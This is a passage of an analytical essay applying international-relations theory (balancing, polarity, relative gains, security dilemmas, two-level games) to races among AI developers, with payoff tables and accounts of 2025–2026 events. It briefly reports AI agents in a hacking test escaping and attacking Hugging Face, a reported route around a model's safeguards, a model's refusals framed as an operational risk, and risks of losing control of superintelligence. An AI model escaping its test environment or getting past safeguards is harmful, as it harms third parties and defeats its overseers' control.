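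| Alliance | Gap between the top two | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 70% |
| Second and third team | 0.1 | 90% |
| First and third team | 0.5 | 50% |

Many scholars of international politics value balancing because it stops any state from dominating the others. In this example, balancing makes the race more dangerous by bringing the two sides closer together, while bandwagoning makes it safer but leaves the leader more dominant. Real allies would not combine their strength so simply, but balancing would still increase the danger as long as an alliance of followers narrows the gap.

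Open releases look most like balancing. Meta and IBM founded the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open AI. It has dozens of members, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not among them. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from companies that trail the frontier, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, and a free model reduces what the leaders can charge. But a trailing company has other reasons to give a model away. It can win users who wouldn't pay for a second-best product, and it may sell them chips or cloud computing. OpenAI also released open-weight models in August 2025, when it held first place on Epoch AI's index.

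The main shared standard of the period doesn't fit the balancing prediction. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software, in November 2024. If developers were balancing, the others that trailed OpenAI would have adopted the protocol to counter its lead. But OpenAI itself adopted it in March 2025, and Google did soon afterwards. That December, Anthropic handed it to a new foundation whose co-founders included OpenAI.

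Other partnerships looked more like bandwagoning. In January 2026, Apple, whose own models were far behind, agreed to base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. On safety, the leaders have mostly worked with one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in 2023. The signatories of the White House accord included both leaders and several companies behind them. When Anthropic took the lead on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, no visible coalition formed against it.

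A developer that comes second can still make a lot of money, so it is closer to the losing candidate in Waltz's example than to a threatened state. This may be why balancing is not more common. Developers might balance more if they came to believe that the first to build some future system would put the rest out of business.

In 1985 the political scientist Stephen Walt amended balance-of-power theory, arguing that states balance against whichever state seems most threatening, not simply the most powerful one. That could explain why a company works with one strong rival and avoids another. But unless someone measures in advance how threatening each company seems, almost any partnership would fit the theory.

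### Two powers or several

The number of dominant powers in a system is its *polarity*. Waltz thought two were safer than several because each knows where the danger comes from and can respond to it on its own. When there are several, a state may misjudge who its enemies are, rely on an ally that fails to help, or leave a threat for others to deal with. The main risk with two is that they overreact to each other, which Waltz considered less serious than miscalculation.

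Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argue the opposite, that wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers towards several. A system of *n* powers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. More pairs give each power more chances to have a friend on one issue who is an opponent on another, which softens conflicts. Each power can also give less attention to any one rival, on average 1/(*n* − 1) of its total. Waltz counts the same pairs but treats them as possible bargains, which make agreement among many powers harder to reach.

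Later statistical studies support parts of both arguments, partly because a system with several great powers can still split into two hostile blocs.

The attention argument is easy to apply to the earlier counts of AI developers near the frontier, which gave two, six or thirteen depending on the cut-off:

| Developers | Pairs | Average share of attention per rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
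| 6 | 15 | 20% |
| 13 | 78 | 8% |

Suppose each developer divides its attention evenly among its rivals, and rushes a release only in response to a rival that gets at least a tenth of that attention. Six developers would still provoke one another, since each rival would get a fifth, but thirteen would not, since each would get only a twelfth. The argument that adding developers reduces rushing depends entirely on there being such a minimum, because the total attention a developer gives its rivals doesn't fall as their number grows. A minimum seems unlikely among AI developers, because a developer can learn a rival's test scores within minutes and cares most about the best model on the market, whoever made it.

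Waltz's side of the dispute has a different problem when applied to AI, because a stable system can still contain a steady race. Deutsch and Singer define a system as stable if it keeps its essential features, no member becomes dominant, most members survive and there is no large-scale war. Two developers could meet the first three conditions while both released dangerous models as fast as they could.

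Race models address danger directly, but they also give conflicting results about the number of developers. A third developer raises the danger in Gan's main scenario but can lower it in Polborn's model. Some of the mechanisms are the same as in structural theories. Waltz expected the two greatest powers to take responsibility for the whole system because each has such a large stake in it. Similarly, in Gan's model each developer takes into account half of the shared hazard when there are two developers, but only a quarter when there are four. Polborn's result comes from dilution, like Deutsch and Singer's, but the gain from a small advantage shrinks rather than a share of attention.

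International theory mostly restates a disagreement about polarity that the race models describe more precisely, and the record can't settle it. In the year to September 2026, the number of developers within half a year of the leader rose by only one, and the scores are too uncertain to be sure of that change. During roughly the same period, developers both weakened their promises and paused training, and the pauses followed accidents.

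### Who gains more from an agreement

Two competitors may refuse an agreement that would benefit both of them if one would gain more than the other. Joseph Grieco made this argument about states in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). A partner that gains more today may use its advantage tomorrow, so a state values an agreement at

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is how much it minds the gap. If it gains 10 and its partner gains 14, the agreement is worth 6 to it when *k* is 1 and −2 when *k* is 3. In the second case it refuses. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that conventional realists see this concern as an obstacle to any substantial cooperation between states.

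The basic race model already accounts for Grieco's point, because concern for relative gains raises enmity. Suppose that the winner of a race earns 1, the loser earns 0.5 and a disaster leaves both with nothing. For a team that cares only about its own earnings, enmity is 0.5. If the team also cares about how much less it earns than the winner, with *k* = 1, a rival's win is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to it, the same as a disaster, so enmity is 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead then has to cut its safety level from 0.4 to 0.2.

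More competitors might weaken this concern, as Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). Suppose a state cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of all the others. If it gains 10 and its only rival gains 14, it falls behind by 4. If there is also a third state, outside the agreement, that gains nothing, the others' average drops to 7 and the first state comes out ahead by 3. With four such outsiders, it comes out ahead by 7.2. Snidal's own model is more general but works in a similar way, because both partners gain on everyone outside the agreement even if one gains more than the other.

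Kenneth Oye had earlier been less hopeful about cooperation among many players in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). He argued that as the number of players grows, they find it harder to agree on terms that suit everyone, to notice who is cheating and to punish the cheat without hurting those who kept their word. This doesn't directly contradict Snidal, whose argument concerns whether competitors want to cooperate, while Oye's is mainly about whether they can make cooperation last.

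Whether Snidal's argument applies to AI developers depends on what they agree to do, because it requires that outsiders don't benefit from the agreement. This condition holds if two developers privately share a defence against hackers, but not if they both slow down, because everyone then benefits from the lower risk of a catastrophe while only those two lose time.

Suppose that sharing a defence is worth 10 to each partner and nothing to anyone else. If the partners agree to slow down, each loses 10, but the added safety is worth 12 to every developer in the industry, including the partners. Both agreements leave the partners better off. The table shows each partner's gain relative to the average of all other developers.

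| Developers in the industry | Two share a defence | Two slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +5 | −5 |
| 6 | +8 | −8 |

Extra developers therefore make it more attractive for two rivals to share a defence and less attractive for them to slow down. If all the developers joined, there would be no outsiders to gain on or fall behind, so Snidal's argument would no longer apply, but Grieco's concern and Oye's difficulties would remain.

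The record is roughly consistent with this. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for unsafe behaviour and published the results, although they were direct competitors. In 2026, developers matched each other on outside evaluators and signed an accord on internal controls, but none has announced an agreement on speed. Competition law may explain much of the lack of such an agreement. The joint tests are also an imperfect example because the results were public, so other developers could learn from them too.

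Snidal's argument extends the basic race model by predicting that developers in a more crowded industry will share safety methods privately more often, in pairs or small groups. Testing this would require a record of what developers share with each other, which they rarely disclose.

### When precautions look like a threat

A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one party takes for its own safety make others less secure and provoke a response. Two countries that want only to defend themselves can end up in an arms race because each mistakes the other's defences for preparations to attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

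Missiles on submarines show why the second point matters. Land-based missiles can destroy an enemy's missiles as well as its cities, so each side has to worry about how many the other builds. Submarine missiles are poor weapons against other submarines, so a state that wants to hunt submarines has to build something else. If each side needs only the ability to retaliate, it can build as many submarine missiles as it likes without forcing the other to respond.

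In *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Alex Ray treats capabilities as offence and safety as defence. Jervis's two questions then become whether an organisation gets further by investing heavily in capabilities or in safety, and whether outsiders can credibly tell which one it is doing. The answers give four possible worlds:

| | Outsiders can't tell safety work from capability work | Outsiders can tell |
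|---|---|---|
| **Capability work brings the advantage** | Doubly dangerous | No security dilemma, and others get a warning |
| **Safety work brings the advantage** | A dilemma, but developers may be able to settle it peacefully | Doubly stable |

Ray thinks AI is in the doubly dangerous world if the analogy fits at all, but he calls the analogy weak and doubts that it gives much strategic insight. He also finds it hard to imagine safety work bringing a real advantage, because a developer can get many of the rewards, such as public support and recruits, just by seeming safe.

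One way the analogy between states and AI developers fails is that a capable model isn't an attack on another developer. It threatens a rival's sales, and perhaps everyone's safety, but the rival can't protect itself by doing more safety work, as a state can by building fortresses. The analogy works much better for the question of whether outsiders can tell capabilities work from safety work.

Some precautions are plainly defensive. A developer that protects its model files from theft threatens nobody, like a state that hardens its missile silos. Other safety work looks much like capability work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways but also makes it a better product. To test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, a developer has to get it to attack something as skilfully as possible. Jervis described a similar problem with submarines, since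 a state may study how to hunt them only to learn how to protect its own. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests escaped and carried out a real attack on Hugging Face.

The first payoff table for two developers has no room for a security dilemma. Speed was the better choice whatever the rival did, so knowing the rival's intentions would have changed nothing. Suppose instead that each developer gets 50 if both are careful and 20 if both are fast. A developer that is fast alone gets 45, and one that is careful alone gets 10. If *p* is the chance that its rival is careful, care is better when

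50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 45*p* + 20(1 − *p*)

or when *p* is more than two-thirds. Two developers that both prefer mutual caution will still race if each thinks the other is only 50% likely to be careful. An outsider who could show each of them what the other was really doing would end the race without any penalty or law.

Some race models already include this kind of choice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 model that combines the security dilemma with features of patent races, such as uncertainty and the advantage of moving first. Another example is *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where racing and pacing are both equilibria in the middle range of hazards.

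Jervis's second question concerns a different kind of ignorance, in which a developer may know exactly how much computing power its rival uses but not what the work is for. Reports of computing power or training dates would then do little to reassure a rival, while an evaluator who understood the research could do more. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training, outsiders had to take its word for what the remaining work was.

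No event in 2025 or 2026 clearly shows a developer speeding up because it mistook a rival's safety work for an attempt to get ahead. Companies seldom explain their timing, and they can race simply because a better model earns more. The theory could describe a real danger and still explain little of what has happened so far.

### Which claims add a prediction

Polarity adds almost nothing to the race models, and Grieco's argument about relative gains is another way of describing enmity. The remaining claims do say something more about developers, and future events could count against them:

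| Claim | Additional prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Safety rules spread from leading developers to others in similar form, even without pressure from governments | Developers change their rules only when their own competitive position changes |
| Balancing | Trailing developers cooperate against the leader and change partners when the lead changes | They keep joining the leader, as most have so far |
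| Snidal on numbers | Private sharing of defences grows as the industry becomes more crowded | Developers share less with each other as new rivals arrive |
| Security dilemma | Evaluators who can identify the purpose of research reduce racing more than reports of its scale | Developers race as hard after they learn that a rival's work is defensive |

The evaluator commitments of September 2026 offer the nearest test. If Google, Meta and xAI admit similar evaluators without a legal duty, the prediction that developers imitate each other will look stronger. Testing the security dilemma would also require allowing the evaluators to tell one developer something about another's research, which raises the same antitrust questions as other exchanges between competitors.

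## Developers inside rival states

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other and with Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba, whose government is a rival of the United States. Most race models include only the competition between companies or only the rivalry between states. If a model includes only companies, it can't show that a foreign developer may catch up after a national rule ends the race at home. Models that include only states treat each country as a single competitor, so they leave out the pressure that companies in the same country put on each other.

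### A rule that ends only the domestic race

An invented example shows how much each omission matters. It uses the basic race model's result that a rival that trails the leader's capability by Δ, with enmity *e* between them, limits the leader's safety to Δ/*e*. Two American developers have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and a foreign developer has 0.7. Enmity is 0.5 between the two Americans and 0.8 between the leader and the foreign developer. The leader has to stay ahead of both rivals, so the lower limit applies.

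| | Limit set by the domestic rival | Limit set by the foreign rival | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | 0.2 |
| National rule | none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Enmity abroad falls to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Both changes | none | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The national rule holds both American developers to the same safety level, so neither can overtake the other by cutting precautions. The leader's safety rises only from 0.2 to 0.25, because the foreign rival now limits how safe it can be. A model of the American companies alone would predict that the leader could be completely safe under the rule. A model of the two states alone would give 0.25 even without the rule, because it leaves out the domestic race. Better relations abroad have no effect on their own, but combined with the rule they double the leader's safety.

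A stricter national rule would let the foreign developer win. If the rule required a safety level of 0.3, the foreign developer could win with a level just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90%. If the rule required complete safety, the foreign developer could win with a level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be about 20%. A government that shared the leader's enmity would still prefer the mild rule. Its expected payoff would be 0.25 with the mild rule and a domestic win, but only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 with a rule requiring complete safety and a foreign win. Rivalry abroad can therefore lead a government to choose the more dangerous rule even if it controls its own companies perfectly.

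### Races between states

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft from 2022, models two states, each with a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3. In every period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that waits may learn enough to deploy the same version more safely, and at level 3 it can no longer cause a disaster.

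In this model, each state suffers a loss of 1 from a disaster and a smaller loss, *e*, from losing the race, where *e* is the level of enmity between the states. Whenever enmity affects the outcome, more of it increases the danger. In the draft's example of a new American weapon, Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up, but Russia might.

The draft also finds that making the technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example, the states are at levels 2 and 1, and *e* is 0.3. If the most powerful version available to a state has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back until one of them learns more. Below about 17%, both always deploy it. By the draft's formulas, research that cut this chance from 21% to 16% would raise the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to 17%. Larger safety improvements would eventually bring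 the overall chance back down.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the case for an American race to build *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all mental work. The case assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and draw three consequences from them:

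- A rival that expected to end up at America's mercy would have reason to attack the project's data centres or chip factories before it succeeded.
- The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities rose too fast for others to catch up, and such a rapid rise would also make it hardest to keep the system under control.
- The few people who controlled the system would gain power over their own country too, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

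The paper concludes that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The paper's table prints these last two payoffs in the reverse of the usual order.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, a state does better by holding back when 10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* is above one in nine. An agreement could therefore work even if inspections were far from perfect.

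The conclusion depends on a state gaining little by racing alone. If that payoff were 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the two outcomes are equally bad for the United States, it goes ahead. An agreement would change this decision only if it cut the chance of China building one to below 10%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

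### Agreements that need support at home

In all these models a state can keep any promise it wants to keep. The political scientist Robert Putnam questioned this assumption in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), which describes international bargaining as a *two-level game*. A negotiator must reach terms with a foreign government and win the consent of legislators, companies and voters at home. In Putnam's terms, a country's *win-set* is the set of agreements its domestic groups would accept. Two governments can make a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

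Suppose that America and China are negotiating how many months developers must test a new model before releasing it. Groups in America would accept up to four months, and groups in China would accept three months or more, so an agreement on three or four months is possible. If a closer race among American companies made them resist anything over two months, no testing period would be acceptable in both countries, even if both presidents still wanted a deal.

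A small win-set also has an advantage. If the American negotiator could show that Congress would reject anything over three months, China might settle for three. Companies that oppose regulation can therefore strengthen their government's bargaining position, as long as they leave it some room to agree.

Putnam also distinguished a government that chooses to break an agreement from one that can't get the domestic support to keep one. He called the second case *involuntary defection*. With AI, this could happen if Congress refused to pass a promised law, or if a company secretly trained a model beyond the agreed limit. Inspectors would therefore have to check the developers as well as their government's intentions.

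Few models of AI competition include both the rivalry between countries and the conditions inside each one. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) comes close, with a diagram of how a country's electricity, water, skilled workers and other domestic conditions affect its national power in AI. The diagram gives the rival country the same structure, and in an arms race each may try to stop the other from improving its position. But the model is qualitative, so it can't show how much safer a domestic rule would make either country's developers.

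*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator that sets minimum safety standards, a company that builds general-purpose AI, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Weak rules for the specialist alone can reduce safety. Suitable standards for both the company and the specialist can improve safety and performance and leave both better off, because the standards commit each to a level of safety. But the model has only one regulator, so it doesn't show whether these gains would survive competition from a country with looser rules.

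### Companies and governments in a simulated race

Simulation games are another way to study both levels together. In Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. They compete to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three lead facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

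Players usually portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government. Company teams told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it until the end of the game. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay, and no team ever delayed over an imminent safety concern. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model in September 2026 is a sign that real companies can be more careful than this, though that model was much less powerful than the systems in the game.

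Alliances in the games usually formed along national lines. The Chinese government and its company often planned their moves together without being told to, while American companies wanted something in return for cooperating, such as favourable regulation, and more often acted without their government's knowledge. In most games, states competed through companies by funding them or buying their services. States competed directly less often, and they often had to nationalise companies first.

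In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a Chinese attack was more likely if two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. A race within one country can therefore provoke a conflict between countries, a danger left out of models that include only one level of competition. Governments agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and some teams commonly broke those agreements.

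These findings are more useful as hypotheses than as evidence of what real governments would do. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the observations and helped write the paper. The paper gives counts for few of the patterns it describes. Most players were young, well-educated, affluent people from Europe and North America, and many felt less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones.

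The rules also produced some of the results. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early. An American attempt to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks, representing opposition in Congress or the courts. The finding that nationalisation was easier in China therefore partly reflects the designers' assumption.

### How governments change the race at home

Governments can change the race without regulating safety, for example by using export controls to hold back foreign developers. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022 but has since loosened the controls several times. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that it now allows sales of NVIDIA's powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently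 acted as if it were in a race.

If export controls cut the foreign developer's capability in the earlier example from 0.7 to 0.5, the foreign limit on the leader's safety would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that America could use part of such a lead to improve safety. But without a domestic rule, the leader's safety would stay at 0.2, because its domestic rival would be as close as before. Controls can also make the foreign rival more hostile. If they widened the capability gap only from 0.2 to 0.25 and raised enmity from 0.8 to 1, the foreign limit would stay at 0.25.

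Merging the domestic developers into one national project would end the contest between them, as the national rule does, and combine their resources. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests a risk in this approach, since a rival is more likely to see a government project as a military threat. If the combined project had a capability of 1.0, its gap would be 0.3 and the foreign limit would be 0.38. If the project also raised enmity to 1, the limit would fall to 0.3.

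Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that governments study nationalisation early, so they don't have to improvise it in a crisis. In their games, American players usually chose a partnership between government and companies over nationalisation. These partnerships often left the final decision about deployment with the companies, so the government gave up much of the control that would have justified intervening.

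### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments also influence developers as customers. On 3 March 2026, the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the department to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the department did so because Anthropic had insisted on keeping some limits on how the government could use its models and had publicly raised concerns. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance.

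Anthropic challenged the two decisions in separate courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California struck one down. The judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the decision "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

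The difference came mainly from the wording of the laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case covers interference by an "adversary", while the law in the D.C. case covers interference by "any person". The appeals court therefore didn't require hostile intent. It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements about safety.

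Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence behind the ruling. Anthropic's model Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the company had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Department of War argued that such a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent. Anthropic was still contesting the ruling in mid-November.

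According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A developer that keeps such restrictions may therefore lose business from both the government and defence contractors to a rival that drops them. The dispute was about how the government could use Anthropic's models, not how carefully the company tests them or how fast it develops new ones, so it is only indirect evidence that governments discourage other safety practices.

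### China as an argument against rules

American opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would let China win. Rendall and colleagues count the Trump administration among these opponents. They also quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in August 2026 of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments loosen rules at home to get ahead and then engage only cautiously with one another abroad, though all say they support responsible AI. The paper also questions whether winning the race would improve national security much.

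In the invented example, the argument from China holds only for strict rules. Any American safety requirement above 0.25 would let the foreign developer win. But without a rule, competition from the domestic rival keeps the leader's safety at 0.2, so a rule could raise it to 0.25 without hurting America's chances against China. The further the nearest foreign rival is behind the nearest domestic one, the more a rule can raise safety in this way. Epoch AI's scores suggest that some increase is possible, since Anthropic and OpenAI were level late in 2026 and the best Chinese model trailed.

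China may also not be racing for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of it in China's public statements and actions, though a secret programme would leave few signs. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organisations linked to the United States created and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. Technology companies do much of the lobbying. Some of those involved probably believe what they say, but companies also benefit if fear of China prevents regulation.

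Domestic competition can then make the international race worse. If companies' warnings about China raised enmity abroad from 0.5 to 0.8, the highest safety level a national rule could achieve would fall from 0.4 to 0.25. Opponents of the rule could then correctly say that it would achieve less. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may also start racing if it comes to believe America already is.

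### The US–China dialogue

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. Axios reported the agreement on 25 September in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The governments planned their next exchange by November.

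A channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other could stop a company's accident from becoming a dispute between them, though it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, China might think the US government had ordered the attack. The situation would resemble a security dilemma, but neither government would have chosen the action that caused it. A quick explanation from the US government might prevent retaliation.

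The US government can give such an explanation only if it knows what happened, and it depends on the developer to find out and report it. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were involved in the Hugging Face attack, and the White House Accord is voluntary, so it can't force companies to report what they find.

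## Where developers are not like states

Waltz compared states to companies, rather than companies to states. He wrote that "states, especially big ones, are like major corporations". Tong (2024), in *State of nature versus states as firms*, points out that Waltz barely used the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's idea that life without a ruler is a war of all against all, though many readers trace Waltz's idea of anarchy to it.

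Waltz borrowed the economic theory of *oligopolies*, markets with only a few sellers. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996), he explains how they differ from crowded markets. With very many sellers, each has to do what the market requires or go out of business. If one makes a better product, the others copy it, and an economist can predict their behaviour without knowing anything else about them. A few large firms have more freedom, because they can manoeuvre against each other and influence the market itself. Waltz accepted that economists can use a theory of oligopoly to say useful things about such firms, but "nothing for sure".

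In a textbook example, the market price depends on how two companies behave, even though their number and costs stay the same. They make identical products at a cost of 10 each, and at a price of P they can sell 100 − P units in total. If they undercut each other, the price falls to 10 and neither makes a profit. If each decides how much to produce and the market sets the price, it settles at 40. If they collude, it is 55. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a similar result for safety, in which two evenly matched firms facing the same hazard may either race or pace themselves.

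Jonathan Kirshner's *The Economic Sins of Modern IR Theory and the Classical Realist Alternative* (2015) criticises much of structural realism, the school that Waltz founded, for misapplying the economics of competition, especially of oligopoly. For AI, this objection most weakens the prediction that developers will grow alike. Sellers in a crowded market copy the best product, but three or four leading developers may be able to stay different.

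In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz observed that few states die while many firms do, and said he would bet on states, perhaps even Uganda, to outlast companies such as Ford and IBM. He also noted that governments restrict markets with rules, including antitrust laws and laws against shooting a competitor. He thought a market resembled international politics only to the extent that the government left firms to fend for themselves.

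### Governments above developers

Three days after Claude Fable 5 gave Anthropic the lead on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to The Tech Portal's *US Govt asks Anthropic to cut access for its latest Fable 5* (2026). Officials had told the company about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

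Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it. *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5* reports that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access was returning.

The leading developer lost the use of its best product for almost three weeks because an official told it to stop, while its rivals' models stayed on sale. A theory that assumes anarchy can't explain this. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists other powers that governments have, including fines, antitrust cases, compulsory safety evaluations and cutting a company off from the electricity grid. Governments can also nationalise developers, as players sometimes tried to do in the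 Intelligence Rising games.

However, the order controlled who could use two models. Neither it nor the White House Accord that followed in September limited how fast Anthropic or anyone else trained the next ones. American developers still had to look after themselves on speed, so this part of Waltz's theory applies to them.

### No lawful use of force

States arm themselves because another state may attack them. *Superintelligence Strategy* applies this logic to AI with "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each state holds back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. Developers can't lawfully threaten each other in this way. If OpenAI believed Anthropic was about to build something dangerous, it could warn officials or the public, but it couldn't lawfully attack Anthropic's computers.

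The closest thing to an attack between AI companies came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though OpenAI hadn't ordered it and Hugging Face isn't a rival developer. A company in Hugging Face's position can sue or call the police, whereas a state would have had to consider retaliating, or at least building the means to do so.

Developers also have less reason than states to worry about relative gains, because they do not use force against each other and a company normally has only its business to lose. That could change if developers came to believe that the first to build superintelligence could coerce everyone else.

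A company can, however, ask the government to act against another company. Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* says that Amazon and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly helped alert senior officials to the problem with Fable 5. The report shows that competitors under a government can affect each other through officials. Waltz's theory doesn't account for this, because states have no such officials to turn to. The report is not good evidence of sabotage. Amazon trains its own models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to want Anthropic's best product off the market.

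### Entry, sale and exit

Great powers seldom appear or vanish within a few years, but developers can. DeepSeek began in July 2023. Singh and Reuel recount that by January 2025 it had released a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best, at a fraction of the cost. Waltz expected the high cost of becoming a great power to protect the existing ones. The high cost of training AI has so far protected the leading developers much less.

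Developers can also leave the field or be bought by another company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, which had been training its own large models. Inflection then turned to selling AI tools to other businesses. In February 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, which kept developing models under its new owner.

Waltz assumes that states want above all to survive. A company's owners may prefer to sell it and give up its independence if the price is high enough. In the basic race model, the option to sell makes racing less attractive. If a losing developer could sell itself for 40% of what winning is worth, its enmity would fall from 1 to 0.6. A leader that was 0.2 ahead of it could then raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.33. The prediction that competitors will do whatever they must to survive is therefore weaker for developers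 than for states.

Companies die more often than states, which strengthens the prediction that competitors grow alike. Because few states die, they become similar mainly by learning from each other. Among companies, the market can also remove those with costly habits, which might include careful testing. This pressure is weaker on developers with other sources of income. Google's parent company, Alphabet, can fund its AI work from advertising for years, while a start-up needs new investors or customers much sooner.

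### Shared suppliers, investors and staff

Waltz expected states to avoid depending on others for anything vital, even if trade would make them richer. AI developers routinely depend on other companies, including competitors, for vital things like chips and funding. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million AI chips from Google, which is both a competitor and an investor in the company. The next month, Microsoft and NVIDIA agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, though both already had large financial ties to OpenAI.

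Developers still show some of the caution that Waltz predicted. They accept dependence on rivals but try not to rely on only one supplier. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon and NVIDIA, and OpenAI has been designing its own. This caution is justified because a supplier can withdraw access. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude.

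Shared investors could make a race less intense. An investor with equal stakes in the two leading developers doesn't mind which one wins, as long as it wins safely, so their enmity in the race model is zero. They would want neither company to cut precautions just to overtake the other. Economists disagree about how much such *common ownership* reduces competition. The managers who choose release dates usually hold shares only in their own company, and investors rarely have equal stakes in both.

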